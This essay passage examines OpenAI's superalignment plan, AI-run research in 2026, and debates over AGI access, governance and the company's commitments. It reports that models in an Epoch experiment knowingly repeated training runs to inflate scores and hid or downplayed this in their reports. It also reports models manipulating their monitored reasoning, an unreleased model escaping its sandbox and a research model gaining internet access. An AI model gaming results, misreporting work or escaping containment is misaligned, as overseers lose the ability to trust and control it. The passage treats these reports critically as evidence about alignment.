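In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to carry out the plan, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist. According to *OpenAI launches superalignment taskforce*, the team had four years to solve the alignment of superintelligence and was promised 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured. The article's author welcomed the commitment but could not see how the plan made the hard parts of the problem any easier. The team meant to build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher of about human level and use it to solve the rest, as Filan (2023) summarised it in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*.

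OpenAI's use of the word "trustworthy" shows that it knew about the difficulty Soares had raised. Much of its announcement dealt with how to establish that trust, including through automated searches for bad behaviour and stress tests of the whole process. The team never got far enough to answer that question. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year into its planned four years. The closure is stronger evidence about the company's priorities than about whether the plan could have worked.

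### AI doing research in 2026

OpenAI kept the idea of using early AI systems to help align later ones. In September 2026 it announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have a full AI researcher by March 2028 and hopes this system will also do alignment research. The agents' success rate rose between January and July. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and the agents did very little high-level planning.

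Outside tests of more independent research have gone worse. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a better way to train a language model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips (GPUs) and no internet access. Epoch compared the results with a recent human-invented method that the models had never seen, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes.

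On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its technique made training much slower. At equal running time, it achieved 15%, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Two newer models still couldn't fully match the human method, though they had probably seen the paper on it during training, so coming up with the idea was not the only obstacle.

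The models also made their results look better than they were. Both repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score, and their working notes show that they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing so "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. It mentioned the repeats only in passing in its report, and Sol left them out of its own.

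In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues tried a more open-ended test, summarised in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors, who graded the work, rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample, though the graders knew the questions unusually well.

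Neither study tested alignment research directly. Epoch's task was to improve a score, which should suit AI better than most alignment work does. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that current training methods improve easy-to-measure abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones. Alignment research involves both. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* points out that some of this research is easier to evaluate than the rest, so AI may take over the experiments long before anyone can rely on it for the theory.

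The inflated results bear more directly on the dispute between Soares and Leike. They confirm that people cannot trust an AI researcher's reported findings without checking them. But Epoch's researchers caught the problem, as Leike said careful reviewers could. They were able to compare the results with a known method and read the models' reasoning, two advantages that may not last. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely less and less on reading its models' reasoning to monitor them, partly because the models are getting better at manipulating that reasoning and partly because they can do more without writing it down.

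There is also evidence in the plan's favour. Owen and Bye note that recent models do far better than models would have done a year earlier. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports fast progress in the abilities that matter for AI research, and greater difficulty in measuring them. The failures of mid-2026 may therefore soon be out of date. As for trust, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, by an Anthropic researcher, describes most current models as "pretty well aligned", and Pachocki calls Astra significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither researcher thinks the problem is solved. Models that knowingly inflate their results don't meet Soares's condition that the early systems be very aligned.

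Pachocki still wants to use an AI researcher to work on alignment, and his reasons show that OpenAI's plan is still largely circular. The company has no satisfactory theory of how a model's training will carry over to new situations, and he thinks it is unlikely to get one soon without help from more powerful AI. But without such a theory, it is hard to know how far to trust that AI. Much as Soares did in 2023, he also warns that alignment may not advance fast enough relative to capabilities. He proposes combining AI-assisted research with slowing down. He believes no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

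## Who should control AGI, and whether OpenAI would keep its word

Even if developers could make an AGI do what they intended, someone would still have to decide whose intentions count. Altman wanted the benefits of AGI, access to it and its governance to be shared widely and fairly. He argued that wide access would improve research, decentralise power and let more people contribute ideas. Soares agreed that the benefits should be shared, but he thought sharing access and governance in the short term was "reckless and destructive".

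### Access

Soares guessed that early AGIs would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage over the rest of the world. He didn't explain how, but in another comment he listed what he expected once machines could do science and engineering, including nanotechnology, uploaded minds and abundant energy. Whoever controls such a system, or the system itself if nobody does, could have weapons that others can't counter. Equal access would then be like "a nuclear bomb in every household". But he thought it critical that everyone have similar access after the acute risk period, the time when nothing yet prevents someone from destroying the world with AI.

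The comparison brings to mind misuse by a malicious neighbour, but it also applies to accidents, which worried Soares far more. A bomb can go off in a well-meaning household. Keeping AGI in one laboratory reduces the number of places where something can go wrong, but it doesn't make a misaligned AGI safe.

The comparison also fits poorly with how OpenAI shares its technology. In a note to the 2023 statement, Altman wrote that the company had given up its early idea of releasing everything and now wanted to work out how to share access safely. Most customers use OpenAI's models through a service, so the company can refuse requests or withdraw access, which nobody can do with a bomb in someone else's house. If these safeguards hold, they address much of the worry about misuse, but not the danger of an AI that its own developer can't control.

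OpenAI later made a fuller case for dispersing power. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, wrote that either a few companies would hold power by controlling superintelligence or people would hold it in a decentralised way, and he thought the second much better. He also argued that no company can ensure a good future alone. For example, if AI makes it easier to create a new pathogen, society as a whole needs defences that work against any pathogen. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, added that broadly distributed power is safer because more of the world can help build such defences. They compared AI to the car, which became broadly beneficial because societies added seat belts, traffic laws and crash tests. They wrote that one of OpenAI's three main goals is to give everyone on Earth "a personal AGI".

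Altman and Soares disagree about whether the holders of AGI could keep one another in check. A rough calculation shows how much this affects the risk. If each holder has a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting a catastrophe, on purpose or by accident, and nobody can stop it, the total risk is about 1% with ten holders and 63% with a thousand. If the other holders can stop 99.9% of catastrophes, the risk from a thousand holders falls to about 0.1%, the same as from one holder whom nobody can stop.

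If AGI gives its holders a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one that nobody can stop, dispersing it wouldn't keep power dispersed for long, because the first holder to use the advantage would take power from everyone else. The car is a poor comparison, since no single crash could end the world and societies had decades to learn from crashes. If early AGI gives only a moderate advantage, though, Altman has the better argument. A sole holder might also be far more dangerous than one of many, because nobody could resist it.

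Altman allows for exceptions in the 2026 principles. He could imagine periods when OpenAI would have to trade some empowerment for more resilience, and expected times when it would need to solve serious safety problems with governments and other developers before going further. This comes closer to Soares's distinction between the short and the long term, but Soares wants to start with the restriction that Altman treats as an exception.

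### Governance

Soares thought that design by committee was a bad way to prevent the destruction of the world. He also doubted that present-day institutions would suit a distant future in which people might run thousands of copies of their brains at a thousand times normal speed. He thought it would be dystopian to bind such people to the will of American taxpayers with ordinary bodies. He was drawn to something in the spirit of distributed governance, but he expected any attempt at it to lead to something much worse.

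Soares endorsed Altman's sentence that "the future of humanity should be determined by humanity", but only on a charitable reading. He took it to mean coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better. Like a vote, CEV would take account of everyone's will, but it would first try to correct for ignorance and poor reasoning. Soares expected a pretty bad result if everyone voted today for a favourite style of government and an AGI imposed the winner.

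Soares saw an "enormous difference" between a small cabal that controls the world directly and an AI that carries out CEV. He opposed the cabal and favoured the AI, with two conditions. Nobody should try to work out CEV under time pressure, and nobody should launch an AGI unilaterally after convincing themselves that it would follow CEV. The second condition matters because outsiders would struggle to tell such an AI from one controlled by a cabal, and would have to take the builders' word that it was acting on humanity's considered wishes rather than the builders' own.

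Altman also wanted great scrutiny of every effort to build AGI and public consultation on major decisions. Soares agreed that people shouldn't try to control the world behind closed doors, but he thought it was acceptable to build defensive technology in private, for example to buy time. He preferred that states do this, since they are at least "semilegitimate". If someone was building superweapons and no state responded, he thought a private group could build the means to thwart them, provided the group didn't itself put people at great risk. He added that most people who think they meet this condition are wrong. This caveat is needed because an AGI company could easily describe its own work as defensive.

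Soares never says who should control the first AGI during the acute risk period. He rejects a cabal, a committee, a popular vote and a hurried attempt at coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Yudkowsky said that month that nobody should build it yet, and he and Soares later argued the same in their book. Soares's comments on governance make more sense as reasons to wait than as an alternative to Altman's plan.

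OpenAI hasn't given details either. Its *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) called for people around the world to decide democratically on the bounds and defaults of AI systems, but admitted that the company didn't yet know how to design a mechanism for this. Three years later, Altman again called for democratic processes to settle key decisions and again described no mechanism. Altman and Pachocki were a little more concrete, and proposed an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when necessary. Soares had complained in 2023 that Altman's language felt like an "applause light", a phrase that wins approval without committing anyone to much, but said that a more detailed proposal might settle his doubts. One LessWrong commenter thought the problem was more fundamental, because humanity has no effective political institution to represent it as a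 whole.

### Whether to trust the statement

Soares praised the Charter clause and the cap on returns, but he warned readers not to take his praise as confidence in the company. He thought OpenAI was not on track to live up to the admirable phrases in its statement and was instead "on track to get everyone killed". He wrote that actions were what ultimately mattered.

Scott Alexander made a similar point on Astral Codex Ten by comparing OpenAI to the oil company ExxonMobil. Suppose ExxonMobil announced that it had listened to the world's leading environmentalists and would do everything they wanted once climate change became a real threat. An environmentalist would be pleased at first, then wonder why the company was still pumping oil and how anyone would know when the threat had become real. Alexander granted that an AI company has a better excuse for changing course later, because warming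 does more harm with every fraction of a degree, while AI may do little harm until it reaches some dangerous level. But he thought even harmless chatbots brought that level closer.

Alexander wanted to think well of OpenAI, whose staff had been kind to him. He distrusted that feeling because he had felt much the same about FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had also written well about doing good.

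In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Alexander asked who would judge the odds, define AGI and decide which rivals were value-aligned. His most practical suggestion was that OpenAI publish firmer triggers, and what it would do when they were met, so that it couldn't change them later. The equivalent for ExxonMobil would be a legally binding promise to change course when warming passed 1.5°C. Meanwhile, he would thank OpenAI and try to hold it to its word, and he set himself a reminder to check in March 2024.

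Readers on LessWrong were divided. One thought the lack of specific commitments made the statement sound mostly like public relations, and another was baffled that Altman hadn't discussed the profit motive. A more favourable commenter conceded that the statement was in some sense "cheap words" but thought it much better that the company's leaders had stated their worldview, including the risk of extinction. The favourable view seems right, if only because critics can later compare a written promise with what the company did.

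That also bears on the EA Forum argument about whether AI developers should lead the public debate. The reader who wanted to keep developers out of that debate later clarified that they should still take part in private discussions. The reader suggested that the public should treat developers more like lobbyists, and that ideally enough skilled programmers would work on safety outside the companies to lead the debate. But outsiders know less about the strongest models than the companies that build them do. Written commitments help a little, because outsiders can test them without having to trust the companies.

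### The cap, the nonprofit and the Charter

In October 2025 OpenAI removed its cap on returns. It turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, which pursues a stated public mission as well as profit, and replaced capped shares with ordinary ones. Taylor (2025) announced in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit owned shares worth about $130 billion and would receive more when the company reached a valuation milestone.

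This serves only part of the cap's purpose. Altman had written that the cap shared the benefits with society and removed the incentive to "capture value without bound" and risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous. The nonprofit's shares give it a great deal of money to spend on good causes. But investors' gains are no longer capped, and the nonprofit now has a financial reason to want a higher share price.

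In 2023 Altman also wrote that the nonprofit could cancel OpenAI's equity obligations to shareholders if safety required it. The nonprofit's present powers come partly from agreements with two state attorneys general. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can also remove them. In safety and security decisions, directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a model's release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

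The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) ties the nonprofit's control to a special class of stock. Only the nonprofit's board can decide to give up this stock, and it must give the state 21 days' notice before agreeing to significantly reduce the stock's rights. Neither document mentions a power to cancel shareholders' equity.

Critics think the nonprofit lost a lot of control in OpenAI's restructuring. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring, found in its *November update* that the nonprofit used to control the company at the management level. It now controls only safety and security decisions and the appointment of directors, and shares the power to dismiss them. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise the campaign, still counted the rule about directors and safety as a "silver lining", according to *The end of OpenAI's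 nonprofit era*. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company.

One partial exception is the nonprofit board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days and most of the directors who had voted against him left. The Delaware agreement requires only two of the nonprofit's directors to stay off the company's board, so the two boards can have mostly the same members. The committee has real power to halt a release, but a few people must be willing to use it. Halting a release may also come too late to prevent the danger Soares has in mind, which could arise while a company is still training a model or using it internally.

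The Charter clause has lasted better. In June 2026, after Altman had published his new principles, the Charter on OpenAI's website still contained the promise to step aside for a safer project and the typical condition for triggering it. The company also agreed with California to publish the Charter, and with Delaware to use its principles in carrying out the mission. Altman's 2026 principles didn't mention the clause, and Euronews (2026) prematurely took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside.

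The wording is no more precise, though, so Alexander's questions are still open, and they are more urgent. If the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 is right, a rival may soon meet the two-year condition, or may have met it already. Under the clause, OpenAI could still decide that it is ahead itself, or that the rival isn't value-aligned.

OpenAI also dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement, according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026). This is weaker evidence than the loss of the cap, because OpenAI told California that the mission in the nonprofit's founding document would stay the same.

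### The pauses and proposals of 2026

OpenAI's defenders can cite its conduct in 2026. In August the company slowed work on its most advanced models. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it attributed the decision to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and to early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's own risk framework. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and that OpenAI was moving resources to safety. In September, Altman talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

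OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models altogether from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Soares had asked for this kind of action, and the company later wrote that it came "at a real competitive cost". But the pause was small compared with the danger he describes, since it lasted eleven days, began only after containment had failed, and ended when OpenAI itself decided to resume.

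OpenAI's changes to its procedures may matter more. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, the company argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). Ideally, the documents would be safety cases, the structured, evidence-based arguments about risk that other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make such arguments as rigorous for AI as for aviation.

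OpenAI had introduced safety cases by November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. It also required one review before staff could use a research model and another before the public could. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These rules apply before release, which makes them more relevant to Soares's worry than a policy about deployment. They also come closer to Alexander's triggers than anything in the 2023 statement, because a review is required at a definite point. But a safety case is a company's argument about its own system, and its value depends on who checks it.

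On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, quotes their two principles: there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive threshold. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they wanted the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

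OpenAI's proposed limit on how far AI may surpass people moves it closer to Soares's view that a sufficiently capable system could overpower everyone. But Altman and Brockman still count on competition to help prevent power from becoming concentrated, and their proposal commits OpenAI to less than the Charter does. In the Charter, OpenAI promised to give way to a safer rival whatever other companies did. The new limits depend on companies agreeing to them, so that the cautious ones don't fall behind. That is a sensible reason for common rules, but it also gives OpenAI an excuse to keep going until its rivals sign up.

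Altman and Brockman didn't say what the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Downes called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is a little harsh for an opening proposal, since other companies would have to help set the limit, but until someone sets it, nobody can tell whether OpenAI has exceeded it.
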